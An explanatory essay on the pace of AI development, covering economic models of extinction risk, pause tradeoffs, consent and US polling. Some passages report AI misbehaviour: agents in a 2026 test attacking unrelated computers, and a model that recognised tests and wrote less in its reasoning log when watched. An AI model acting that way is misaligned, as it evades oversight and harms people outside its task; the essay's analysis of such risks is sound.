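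The technology is the same as in the other case, but with log utility v(c) is 6 + ln(c), so consumption has to rise to e^4, or about 55 times today's level. That takes 40 years and carries a 33% risk that everyone dies.

The curve also helps explain why rich and poor people might disagree. At a 2% risk and γ = 2, the average American would rather never run AI. By the same formula, someone who consumes half as much would want to run it for about five years, because a year of that person's life is worth only 2.5 years of their consumption.

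Jones prefers values of γ above 1 because, with log utility (γ = 1), the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite income, which he finds unappealing. I suspect most people would agree, but this is a judgement about which answers are sensible, and he offers no measurement of γ.

### Longer lives and the patient planner

In his second model, the planner either launches AI permanently, with a one-time risk of extinction at the start, or never launches it. Without AI, incomes grow by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The highest extinction risk the planner should accept is as follows.

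| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the death rate | Infinite income | Infinite income, half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost log) | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2, infinite income raises the value of a year of life only from 6 to 7. That gain on its own would justify a risk of one in seven, or 14%. But ordinary growth would have delivered half of the gain anyway, once we discount the future, so the limit is half as high, at 7.1%.

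Longer lives make much more difference. Halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200, which raises the limit for γ = 2 from 4.9% to 29%. Extinction and ordinary death both take years of life, so the planner can weigh one directly against the other, however little extra income is worth. Someone who thinks AI will mainly make us richer should therefore accept far less risk than someone who thinks it will cure diseases.

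Jones then makes the planner care more about the future. With γ = 2, infinite income and no medical progress, this change lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%, but when medical progress lengthens lives, the same change raises it from 30% to 91%.

This result appears to contradict *Astronomical Waste*, where caring about the future means putting safety first. The difference comes from two of Jones's assumptions. First, his planner counts everyone who will ever live and keeps the birth rate constant, so a lower death rate makes the population grow faster forever. Second, the planner must launch now or never. A very patient planner who could wait would lose almost nothing by launching later, and could get the longer lives at a much lower risk. Concern for future generations therefore doesn't by itself require accepting the 91% gamble.

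### Slow adoption while people learn

Jones's planner knows the size of the risk, but in reality people may discover how harmful a technology is only after they depend on it. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model this problem in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. They give the example of schools that adopt language models and can't get rid of them once it's clear that students are learning less.

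In their model, each sector of the economy can keep its old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. There is some chance that the new technology will turn out to be badly harmful. If it does, some of the sectors that switched will be unable to go back. A sector should switch only when

today's gain > (yearly chance that the harm appears) · (chance of being stuck) · (loss if stuck)

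In one example, there is a 20% chance that the harm exists, and if it does, it takes 20 years to appear on average. Each year without a disaster therefore lowers the chance that the harm exists, to about 8% after 20 years and about 3% after 40. The sectors where misuse would do the least damage should adopt the technology first, and most of the others should follow once people are fairly sure that it is safe.

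Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%. Faster growth slows adoption because a more capable technology is assumed to do more damage when misused, so a sector that cannot stop using it suffers losses that grow as fast as the technology does. At a 4% discount rate, the present value of a permanent loss is about 71 times the first year's loss if it grows by 2.6% a year, and 500 times if it grows by 3.8%. The benefits also lie further in the future when growth is faster, so a short delay sacrifices relatively little.

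The 60-year figure therefore depends heavily on the growth rate being just below the discount rate. It also depends on the damage being large. If the damage is smaller than what the technology produces, faster growth should mean faster adoption. In the model, people also learn at the same speed no matter how few sectors have adopted the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman say that trying it in a few sectors might teach people more, which would be a reason to start some sectors earlier.

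Their argument concerns the use of AI rather than its development. In their model, the new technology keeps improving while most of the economy waits to adopt it. A country could follow their advice by keeping AI out of schools and power stations while its developers trained stronger models as fast as they liked. Slow adoption doesn't help much if the danger comes from training.

They also find that companies left to themselves adopt the technology too quickly, because a company bears only part of the damage it causes. Companies may even adopt it in the wrong order across sectors, since they can profit from misuse that does great harm to everyone else. Their example is a social media platform that earns money from AI disinformation. A tax set separately for each sector could correct this. Where that is impractical, a regulator could keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until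 the risk is low enough.

### Comparing the models

| Model | Whose welfare counts | What it assumes about risk | Best speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom (2003) | Everyone who could ever live, added up | Extinction loses billions of years, and waiting is almost harmless | As slow as safety requires, even by millions of years |
| Bostrom (2026) | People alive today | Safety work lowers the launch risk while people go on dying | Usually launch within about 15 years, and sometimes now |
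| Binder | Humanity as a whole, judged by its survival | Launch risk falls while other dangers continue | Wait until the two rates match, about 38 years in the example |
| Jones, choosing how long to run AI | A fixed population that lives on its income | 1% or 2% for each year of use | Run AI for 40 years, for 4.5 years or never |
| Jones, launching now or never | Everyone alive now or later, with the future discounted | One risk at launch, which nobody can reduce | Launch now if the risk is below the limit, otherwise never |
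| Acemoglu and Lensman | Everyone, through output minus damage | Harm may appear later and be impossible to undo | Adopt over 40 to 60 years, safest sectors first |

### Treating the risk as fixed

Jones warns that AI's benefits and its extinction risk rise together, since the AI most likely to transform living standards is also the most likely to be dangerous. People using these models often make the mistake of comparing the benefits of a more powerful AI, such as faster growth and better medicine, with the risk they had in mind for a weaker one. Jones's limits are estimates of how much risk the benefits would justify, not of how much risk the more powerful AI would carry.

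The same mistake also leaves out the value of waiting, as Bostrom's comparison of now with never did. In Jones's case of infinite income, longer lives and γ = 2, launching is better than never launching if the risk is below 30%. Suppose the risk is 20% and a year of life today is worth 6. The expected total for each person alive today is then 325 if nobody ever launches and 373 if the launch comes now. But if safety work removed a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the risk would fall to 11.8% after five years, and launching then would give an expected total of 401. Waiting five years is better than launching now if it gets the risk below about 18.4%.

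Jones acknowledges in his conclusion that he left out safety spending and delay. In an online extension of *The AI Dilemma*, Houlden added ordinary growth of 2% a year outside the period when AI runs. This cuts the optimal time to run the AI from 37 years to 15 when utility is almost logarithmic. He then tried a six-month pause before switching on an AI that brings 30% growth and a 1% yearly risk. The pause lowered the yearly risk by a twentieth or a tenth. It was worthwhile only if extra income kept much of its value and either people discounted the future lightly or the risk fell by the full tenth. In the best case, the pause raised the value of the future by 3.27%. Where it wasn't worthwhile, it lowered that value by around 0.4%.

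Houlden also calculated the best length for a pause, and at first found that few cases justified one. In August 2025, he reported an error in that calculation and said that, with the code corrected, more cases justified a pause. The post still shows the original table, which therefore understates the case for pausing.

Spending money can also reduce the risk. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) starts from the $10 million that American policymakers typically use as the value of a life. Avoiding a 1% chance of death is then worth $100,000 per person, more than the average yearly output per person of about $85,000. His main case assumes a 1% risk of extinction over ten years. Safety spending could remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's output would remove a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8%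 of output every year for the decade, or 8.3% if the risk is only 0.5%.

These calculations give no weight to future generations. In most of the cases he tries, spending at least 1% of output a year is justified, although spending nothing can be best if the risk is low and money does little to reduce it. The weakest input is how much each dollar reduces the risk, because he assumes it and nobody has measured it. Even so, he told the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

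Growiec and Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)* also finds that even a low p(doom), or chance of an AI catastrophe, justifies very large safety spending. In some of their scenarios, the decision-maker would prefer that nobody developed transformative AI.

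## Judging whether slower development is safer

Every calculation that favours waiting includes a guess about how much safer another year would make the next advance. Waiting adds to the danger if existing AI is already dangerous, and if researchers learn little in that year, it only postpones the danger of the next advance.

### The danger of staying and the danger of moving

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, use an economic model to argue that faster technological progress would probably lower the chance of an existential catastrophe, or at least not raise it. They mean a catastrophe that kills everyone or permanently cuts the world's welfare to almost nothing. If X is the hazard added up over all future time, humanity's chance of surviving forever is

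e^(−X)

so everything depends on whether speed raises or lowers X.

State hazard builds up year after year. *Book Review*, an online review of the paper, gives the example of a 0.2% yearly chance of nuclear war, which adds up to 18% over a century and 86% over a thousand years. If a later technology ended the danger, the total risk would be 33% if it arrived in 200 years, but only 18% if it arrived in 100. Stopping development for good would be the worst choice, because even a tiny yearly hazard makes a catastrophe almost certain in the end.

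The argument works only if later technology is safer. If the hazard never falls far enough, X is infinite and speed makes no difference to whether humanity survives forever. Goff (2025), summarizing their work, adds that acceleration can raise short-term risk even when it lowers the total, because the dangerous period comes sooner. That matters a lot to someone who mainly cares about people alive now.

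Trammell and Aschenbrenner call step hazard transition risk, and one of their examples is building an AI with unknown but immediate effects. They let this hazard grow with the speed of progress, raised to a power ζ. Making the same discoveries twice as fast takes half as long, so the total danger changes by a factor of

2^ζ / 2 = 2^(ζ−1)

When ζ is 1, speed makes no direct difference, because the world takes the same dangerous steps on earlier dates. When ζ is 2, experiments are more dangerous together than one after another, so going twice as fast doubles the total risk from these steps. According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), there may then be a limit to how fast it is safe to go, but the safest speed is still above zero as long as any state hazard exists.

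Nobody knows ζ for AI. One reason to think it's above 1 is that developers who take steps close together have less time to learn from each one. Zvi, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, quotes the policy writer Samuel Hammond, who says that human delays used to automatically give researchers time between models to study new abilities and design better tests. Hammond expects that once AI does all the research, a leap that recently took three to six months could happen every 24 hours. This is a bold extrapolation, but even a much smaller speed-up would remove most of that time.

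### Does safety improve with time or with wealth?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give an example in which acceleration is disastrous. The hazard is the level of technology multiplied by a policy factor, 1/(1 + t)², which falls as the years pass regardless of what technology does. Suppose that the hazard starts at 5% a year and technology grows as (1 + t)^k. The total is then

X = 0.05/(1 − k)

for any k below 1. If k is 0.5, the chance of catastrophe is about 10%. If k is 0.9, it is 39%, and if k is 1 or more, catastrophe is certain. Technology outruns a safety effort that has its own timetable.

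One argument for faster growth is that it would lead society to adopt good safety policy sooner. As in Jones's models, people value safety more as they get richer, so they give up a larger share of their income for it. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes an earlier version of this argument by Aschenbrenner, in which growth makes each year more dangerous at first but reduces the number of dangerous years.

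One commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 online discussion, objected that even a rich society may spend money on dangerous technology because it fears a rival. I find this persuasive for AI, where the companies are already very rich and say that competition makes it harder to be cautious. *The Economics of p(doom)* also considers a world in which AI does not reduce existential risk and that risk rises with consumption. In that world, faster growth makes extinction more likely.

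In the 2024 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner wrote that acceleration typically raises risk only if policy fails badly enough or if acceleration itself adds to the danger. People who want to slow AI down usually believe both are true. The paper also considers all technology speeding up together, whereas a company that trains stronger models sooner speeds up AI but not vaccines, treaties or computer security. *AI acceleration*, an article in the newsletter Faster, Please!, therefore goes further than the paper's model supports when it calls acceleration "the solution to AI risk".

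### When an extra year helps

Suppose that AI needs five more advances before it is safe to live with. Each advance carries a 4% risk of catastrophe if developers prepare for one year beforehand, or 3% if they prepare for two. These invented numbers illustrate the tradeoff between the two hazards.

| State hazard per year | Total risk with one year before each advance | Total risk with two years |
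|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 20.5% | 18.3% |
| 1% | 22.5% | 22.3% |
| 2% | 26.3% | 29.8% |

The second year lowers the risk of each advance by one percentage point, so the slower schedule is safer overall if a year at the current level carries less than about 1% risk. At 2%, the slower schedule makes people less safe, even though each advance is safer.

Other technologies can also become dangerous while AI is delayed. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) gives synthetic biology as an example and sets out the argument that an aligned superintelligence, if it arrived first, could help humanity through these other dangers. Suppose AI carries a 10% risk now and synthetic biology will carry a 5% risk if it matures without such help. If AI comes first and an aligned superintelligence removes the synthetic biology risk, the total risk is 10%. If AI comes second and is no safer by then,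 the total is 14.5%. Waiting is safer only if it reduces the AI risk to below about 5.3%, about half its current level.

That test is demanding, but it assumes that synthetic biology would become dangerous during the delay. A pause of a year or two would probably end before most of that danger developed.

### What the time would be for

Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023. He says the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By contrast, he calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI and how it goes wrong.

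This is a good argument about when research is most productive. It also implies that some of the most useful research can't be done until more capable models exist, which is Bostrom's reason for putting the pause as late as possible. Amodei thinks the useful period has begun, but someone who expects the next generation of models to provide even better evidence could use the same reasoning to wait.

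According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wants to use the time for four things:

- running the company's operations more carefully
- aligning models with human values
- interpretability, the science of understanding what happens inside a model
- testing and evaluating models for longer.

Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee whom Zvi quotes, has a longer list that includes experienced outside auditors, stronger ways to control models, thorough investigations of individual cases of bad behaviour, and better preparation for biological threats. He guesses there is a 40% chance of an outcome about as bad as extinction or worse, though he calls his numbers very approximate.

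The incidents of summer 2026 are the best evidence that this work is behind schedule. During a test, a group of OpenAI's agents attacked computers unrelated to their task. Amodei says nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but similar, less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. He worries that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable group could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. According to Zvi, OpenAI's training had contained a problem for months, and the company discovered it only after the attack.

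A company can't supervise its systems well enough if it learns what they have been doing from the damage they cause. It's less clear how long that would take to fix. Better monitoring and stricter isolation might take weeks or months, while developing models that aren't disposed to attack anyone might take far longer. The incidents involved existing models, so they also show that state hazard is already above zero. A pause in training would not by itself have made those models safe to run.

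### A year or two, or many years

Amodei estimates that spending an extra year or two on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small", and that a full pause is neither possible nor desirable. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. The complaint seems fair, because Amodei shows convincingly that care matters, but two years of care could reduce the risk and still leave it large.

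The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) writes for the group that, even with AI to help them, researchers are more than a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence. *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously*, an online essay from 2025, asks whether the problem needs 10 to 30 years of sequential research. If each result depends on the one before it, hiring ten times as many researchers won't make the work ten times faster.

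Optimists reply that humans only have to build an AI that is somewhat more capable than they are, honestly shares their aims, and has enough time to align a superintelligence for them. The disagreement is then about whether people could recognise such an AI. If it only appeared to share their aims, they would be handing the hardest part of the problem to a system that might not try to solve it.

Slow safety research doesn't always strengthen the case for a long delay. Suppose the next step carries a 10% risk, and each year at the present level carries a 1% risk. If research halves the step risk in two years, the first year of waiting lowers it by 2.9 percentage points, well above the 1% risk of waiting. If halving takes ten years, the first year lowers it by only 0.7 points, so waiting does more harm than good. But if the next step carries a 50% risk, even the slower research lowers it by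 3.3 points in the first year. People who want to wait for decades therefore need to believe the next step is very dangerous or the present level is fairly safe, and most of them believe both.

The measures now under discussion would delay AI progress by much less than either side wants. Amodei suggests making companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a new frontier model to improve later ones. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait would delay these milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively, if it stayed in place throughout. These estimates are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty. On these figures, Amodei's wait would provide between a twelfth and a sixth of the year or two he hopes for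 before AI research is fully automated.

### How fast safety research moves

The speed of safety research is harder to measure than the speed of capability research. METR measures the length of tasks a model can complete, but there is no agreed unit for progress in alignment. In 2025, Amodei wrote that AI as a whole was further ahead than interpretability, the effort to understand its inner workings, although several recent breakthroughs had persuaded him that interpretability was on the right track.

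Some evidence from 2026 suggests that existing safety methods become less effective as models improve. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) describes the tests of OpenAI's Astra model. In about half of them, Astra could tell that it was being tested, so its good behaviour was weak evidence of how it would behave elsewhere. Researchers also read a written log of Astra's reasoning, but it wrote down much less when they told it that someone was reading the log. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. If methods keep becoming less effective, researchers will have to keep inventing new ones just to check models as reliably as they do now.

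AI can help with safety research, but it may help less than it does with capability research. Capability researchers can often score an idea automatically, while someone has to judge whether an alignment idea really worked. Faisal reports that no model in METR's results met the standard on work that calls for judgement, which also suggests that safety research may gain less. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* reports that the METR researchers who visited Anthropic guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's progress, but that figure comes from a measure of capability. Lifland calls the companies' plans for AI-assisted safety research "nebulous".

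The amount of safety work done before each advance matters more than the number of months it takes. Suppose an advance used to take 12 months, and AI now makes capability research twice as fast and safety research one and a half times as fast. The next advance takes six months, in which safety researchers do what used to be nine months of work, a quarter less than before. Delaying the advance by two months would make up the difference, because eight months of safety research at the new speed equals 12 at the old speed.

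If both kinds of research doubled in speed, no delay would be needed to keep the old balance between them. But that balance might still be inadequate, and some preparation doesn't speed up much, since a parliament still has to debate a law even if AI can draft it in a minute.

### How a slowdown could backfire

One worry is that chips and ideas will pile up during a pause and companies will then use them all at once. Suppose again that ζ = 2, and that one advance in a year carries a 1% risk while two in the same year carry 4% together. Two advances spaced evenly over two years carry a total risk of about 2%. If everybody pauses for the first year and makes both advances in the second, the risk is 4%. Safety work during the pause would have to halve the risk of the later advances to offset the increase.

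The reply is to limit the speed after the pause as well. If only one advance is allowed each year, the 4% falls back to 1% a year, and anything researchers learned during the pause lowers it further. What the pause covers also matters. Anthropic has postponed the start of its next base model's training by at least six weeks while continuing other research. Lifland estimates that this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is a little higher. His estimate is evidence that companies can make up lost time quickly if they keep working on everything else.

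A second worry is that careful developers fall behind careless ones. Suppose the next step carries a 5% risk if the leader takes it first and a 10% risk if its less careful rival does, and the rival has a 30% chance of being first. The overall risk is 6.5%. If the leader slows down and cuts its own risk to 3%, but this raises the rival's chance of being first to 50%, the two changes cancel out and the overall risk is still 6.5%.

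A company that slows down loses ground to its competitors. According to TechTrenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei says that Anthropic held its Mythos model back from February to June and probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Between countries, however, the loss may be smaller than people expect, partly because China is short of chips. ChinaTalk also points out that each step up in capability takes several times more computing power than the last, so a company that gives up a large share of its computers loses proportionally less ground. If a step takes ten times more computing power, for example, giving up half of its computers sets the company back about 0.3 of a step.

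The third worry is that work moves out of sight. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* notes that the 1963 test ban treaty left out underground nuclear tests, which other countries couldn't detect from a distance. It argues that AI self-improvement is also hard to detect, because a data centre training its successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. Delaying the release of finished models can make this worse, since a company's internal models keep improving while the public sees older ones.

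But AI work can become secret without a slowdown. Hammond expects new models to be private by default once they arrive very quickly. Secrecy is therefore a reason to put inspectors inside the companies however fast development goes. It counts against a slowdown only if the slowdown drives work to places inspectors can't reach, which could happen if a rule covered only some countries or companies.

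### Speeding up protection first

Different technologies can develop at different speeds, though the discussion so far has treated speed as a single choice. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which means delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect us, particularly from existential risks. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has argued for a related approach called defensive acceleration, which means speeding up technology that makes defence easier than attack, such as more secure software and protection against pandemics.

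This helps with the problem of waiting at a dangerous level. In the table above, preparing for two years before each advance led to a total risk of 29.8% when the state hazard was 2% a year. If better defences cut the hazard to 0.5%, the same schedule leads to 18.3%, and waiting becomes safer than hurrying. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* similarly argues that reducing other dangers could give people more time to work on alignment without adding to the overall risk. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* suggests that several years of this could be quite valuable if transformative AI is near, and would mean redirecting effort within science rather than slowing science down.

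Slower development may also sacrifice less progress than people fear. Rodriguez argues that today's models could still transform medicine and science if companies built nothing stronger, because people have barely begun to use them. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan think that with the right preparation, capabilities might progress faster than they do today while the risks of automated AI research stay manageable. They work at the Institute for Progress, a think tank that generally favors more innovation, but they want the United States to prepare to pace AI self-improvement.

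The main difficulty is telling protective technology from dangerous technology. As El Espectador's *La paradoja de frenar la IA* points out, an AI that can find a weakness in software can either exploit it or help repair it before an attacker finds it, so less capability doesn't always mean less risk. Who gets access first can matter more than the technology itself. If the people who maintain hospital and banking software get the model three months before everyone else, it does more to protect than to harm.

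Research inside AI companies raises the same difficulty. Anthropic's 14-day wait doesn't apply to work on alignment, security and safety. This exemption is sensible because it gives safety researchers two weeks in which only they can use the new model. But TechTrenches objects that the company itself decides which work counts as safety. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably is useful for safety and also improves the product, so a company in a hurry has a strong incentive to call it safety research.

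## Deciding whose consent is needed

An AI company that decides how fast to develop AI also decides how much danger everyone else faces. Even if the expected effects are good, it imposes a risk on billions of people who never agreed to it, many of whom would refuse if asked.

### Who bears the danger

Häggström complained that Bostrom's 2026 paper never mentions consent, but Bostrom had discussed it earlier. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2020), Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn give the example of a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI but would bear her share of the danger if someone built superintelligence. They call this a risk externality, meaning that the people who choose a risk bear only a small part of it and others bear the rest.

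If 10,000 people own or run a company whose product might kill everyone, they make up about one in 830,000 of the people who could die. Each of them faces the same personal danger as the girl, but they can expect far more money and power if things go well. Suppose a launch kills everyone with probability p, and count a person's remaining life as 1. Someone who would gain G from a successful launch is better off with it, on purely selfish grounds, when

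(1 − p) · G > p

At a 5% risk, the gain has to be worth at least 5.3% of a life. A founder whose gain is worth half a life should accept a risk of up to 33%, while a villager whose gain is worth a hundredth of a life should accept no more than 1%.

Bostrom and his co-authors conclude that fairness requires giving the girl a share of the benefits that matches her share of the risk. They extend this to a general Risk Compensation Principle, under which policymakers should consider compensating people for the risk itself. Compensation after the harm wouldn't work, because a catastrophe could leave nobody to pay or receive it.

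They also warn that a company that had to pay for every risk it created, but couldn't charge for every benefit, would avoid many useful experiments. If AI cured dementia, for example, patients would gain far more than the company earned. Because the externalities run in both directions, they can't show on their own that companies go too fast. But they do make a company's willingness to take a risk poor evidence that the risk is good for everyone else, a problem that also appears in models of AI races.

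### What the people at risk should get

Bostrom and colleagues ask how the prospect of superintelligence should change a policy, whatever political views someone starts with. They don't recommend a particular speed. They want progress to come soon enough for people alive today to enjoy it, but they also want safety techniques that work without excessive cost or delay, and conditions that encourage developers to use them. They want governments either to make decisions much faster than usual or to be able to slow AI development until they can keep up. If consent matters, the second option looks better, since public debate takes time.

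Everyone who bears the risk should also get some of the gains. The paper describes an economy in which 5% of output could give every person on Earth $40,000 a year and excellent healthcare. The world economy would have to grow to 50 to 75 times its 2017 size, which means doubling about six times. A state that rich might need to give away only 0.1% of its income to end poverty everywhere. Whether it gave anything at all would then matter much more than whether it gave 0.1% or 10%. The paper calls this minimal generosity "epsilon-magnanimity", after the symbol mathematicians use for a very small quantity.

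Somebody still has to hand over the 0.1%, and if one company or government ended up controlling almost everything, the girl in Azerbaijan would have no way to claim her share. This is one reason to spread power as well as money. The paper also argues that most people would rather be certain of controlling their own life than take a 10% chance of controlling ten people's lives and a 90% chance of controlling nobody's, including their own.

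Many Americans doubt that the gains will reach everyone. TechRadar's *New study finds most Americans think the pace of AI development is* describes a YouGov poll for The Economist in which people expected high earners and technology giants to benefit and low-paid workers to be at risk. Even a fair share of the gains would not amount to consent, because a person might prefer to have neither the money nor the danger.

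### What Americans say about speed

In the newest national poll on the question, by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, 64% of adults said AI is developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The margin of error is 2.9 percentage points. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) gives the other answers to the same question.

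Other pollsters worded their questions differently. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) allows people to say they are unsure. Balara's *Fox News Poll* (2025) describes a choice between caution and staying ahead of China. TechNet, a technology industry group, asks about other countries moving faster in its *National Tracking Poll* (2025). Mousicos's *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (2026) reports a survey in which the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette asks about superintelligence itself.

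| Poll | Date and sample | Wording | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, from Labow and the Los Angeles Times | 24–28 September 2026, 2,140 adults | AI development is "too fast", "about right" or "too slow" | 64%, 27%, 8% |
| Bryson Gillette, from Mousicos | End of September 2026, 1,000 registered voters | Companies building AI that is smarter than humans at nearly everything | 58% oppose |
| Pew Research Center | 17–23 February 2026, adults | AI is advancing "too quickly", "at about the right pace", "too slowly", or "not sure" | 63%, 19%, 2%, 16% |
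| Fox News, from Balara | Published 18 December 2025, registered voters | A careful approach "to manage potential risks to the U.S.", or rapid advancement "to stay ahead of countries like China" | About 80%, 20% |
| TechNet | 22–24 November 2025, 1,978 registered voters | Other countries are moving faster on AI, "potentially threatening America’s long-term global security" | 69% concerned |

Pew and AP-NORC found almost the same share saying "too fast", but Pew found fewer people in the other two groups. The "not sure" option may have attracted people who would otherwise have called the pace about right. If we leave out the unsure, the share of Pew's respondents who thought AI was advancing too quickly rises from 63% to 75%.

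The Fox News question ties each speed to a particular reason and offers no middle answer. Someone who wants caution to protect jobs, or speed to cure diseases, has no option that fits. People content with the present pace also have to choose one of the two, and most of them probably chose the careful approach, which would help explain why it was so popular.

In its question, TechNet mentioned only the danger of being slow, and 69% of voters shared that concern. The AP-NORC poll listed competition with China among other items, and slightly fewer than half of adults called it extremely or very important. About eight in ten said the same about keeping AI under human control. One person could consistently give all these answers, because someone can worry about China and still want everyone to slow down.

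Across these wordings, few Americans say they want faster AI development. Between 2% and 8% do when pollsters ask only about the pace, and about 20% do when pollsters describe speed as a way to beat China.

### What researchers say, and the call for a prohibition

AI researchers are more divided. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues (Grace et al., 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). One question was which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower rate, 27% the current speed and 38% a faster one.

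Researchers understand the technology better than the public does, but many of them make their living from its progress. More importantly, the survey came well before the incidents of 2026, so it is weak evidence of what researchers want now.

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition would last until there was broad scientific consensus that the work would be safe and controllable, and strong public support for the work. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped lay the foundations of modern AI, signed the statement.

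The statement puts the burden on those who want to build superintelligence. By the Bryson Gillette figures, they haven't met the second condition, at least in America. Critics can object that a few determined dissenters could block a scientific consensus for decades while people died of diseases that superintelligence might have cured. Supporters can reply that medicines also stay off the market until there is good evidence they are safe, and that the statement doesn't restrict narrower medical AI. The comparison with medicines is fair, but regulators approve drugs without waiting for nearly every scientist to agree. The consensus condition would be more workable if it named a body to decide and the evidence that would satisfy it.

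Public support may also become harder to interpret as AI improves. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a "super-persuader", an AI that could talk almost anyone into almost anything, so that a person's agreement would no longer show that a deal was in their interest. They suggest that consent might count only if the person had a capable AI adviser of their own. If the public comes to support superintelligence after hearing the case from a super-persuader, that support would be weak evidence that superintelligence is in the public's interest.

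### The sick, the old and the poor

Nobody asks sick people whether they consent to a delay. Suppose a woman has a disease that will kill her in three years, and most people, who are healthy, vote for a five-year pause in AI development. If an earlier launch would have produced a cure in time, she will die because of the pause. Giving everyone a veto doesn't help, because people who oppose the launch could veto it and the patient could veto the delay, so neither option would be allowed.

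Supporters of a slowdown can answer that waiting leaves the patient with a disease she already had, while a launch endangers people who were safe before. A dying patient may reasonably try an experimental drug that could kill her, but she has no right to try one that could also kill her neighbours. The best reply is that a prohibition stops a willing developer from helping a willing patient, which goes further than withholding help, and that the neighbours will eventually get sick too.

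The neighbours still have the better argument about who must justify their position. Most of us think it takes a stronger reason to put someone in danger than to leave them without a benefit, so people who want speed owe the rest of us good evidence of safety. But the patient's claim also counts, and a slowdown that adds little safety would wrong her.

Old people have the most to lose from waiting, but there is little sign that they want AI to go faster. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* reports that 79% of Americans aged 65 and over say AI is advancing too quickly, the highest share of any age group. The AP-NORC poll, by contrast, found more concern among people under 30 than among those 60 and over. Neither result shows whether old people would accept some danger in return for a longer life, because the questions about speed didn't include that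 trade-off.

Pasquini (2026), in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, reports that Americans are open to AI for healthcare tasks from scheduling to diagnosis but generally want a human to review its work. This finding supports faster use of medical AI more than faster development of superintelligence.

People in poor countries have at least an equal claim to a say, since Jones's model implies that they should accept more risk for the same growth. But that implication holds only if the extra income reaches them. If the gains stay in the United States and China, people elsewhere bear the risk without benefiting. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so an American majority cannot accept the risk or refuse the benefits on everyone's behalf.

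### How much weight polls deserve

Most people have spent little time thinking about superintelligence, and their survey answers depend partly on the wording. "Too fast" is also vague, since someone who wants companies to wait 60 days between models and someone who wants a permanent ban would both choose it. People can easily call for a slowdown when the question doesn't mention what they might lose from one.

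On the other hand, a patient can refuse an operation without knowing how to perform it. Experts can estimate the chance of a catastrophe, but they aren't experts on how much danger other people should accept. The polls are good evidence that Americans don't want AI to speed up, but much weaker evidence for any particular way of slowing it down.

Elections have more authority, but voters choose between parties on many issues at once. NDTV's *Could AI Development Finally Slow Down After Blue Sweep?* (2026) reports that AI shares fell after the Democrats' sweeping victory in the November midterms, as investors worried about a slower build-out. The result is weak evidence that voters wanted pacing. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither party to do a good job.

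### Whether using AI counts as approval

Defenders of rapid AI development can point out that people keep choosing to spend their own time and money on AI. Pew Research Center's *The Gender Gap in AI* (2026) reports that 49% of American adults use chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, although Pew changed the question in between. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 51% had used AI to research topics they were curious about, up from 37% a year earlier. On this view, a subscription is better evidence of what people want than an answer to a pollster.

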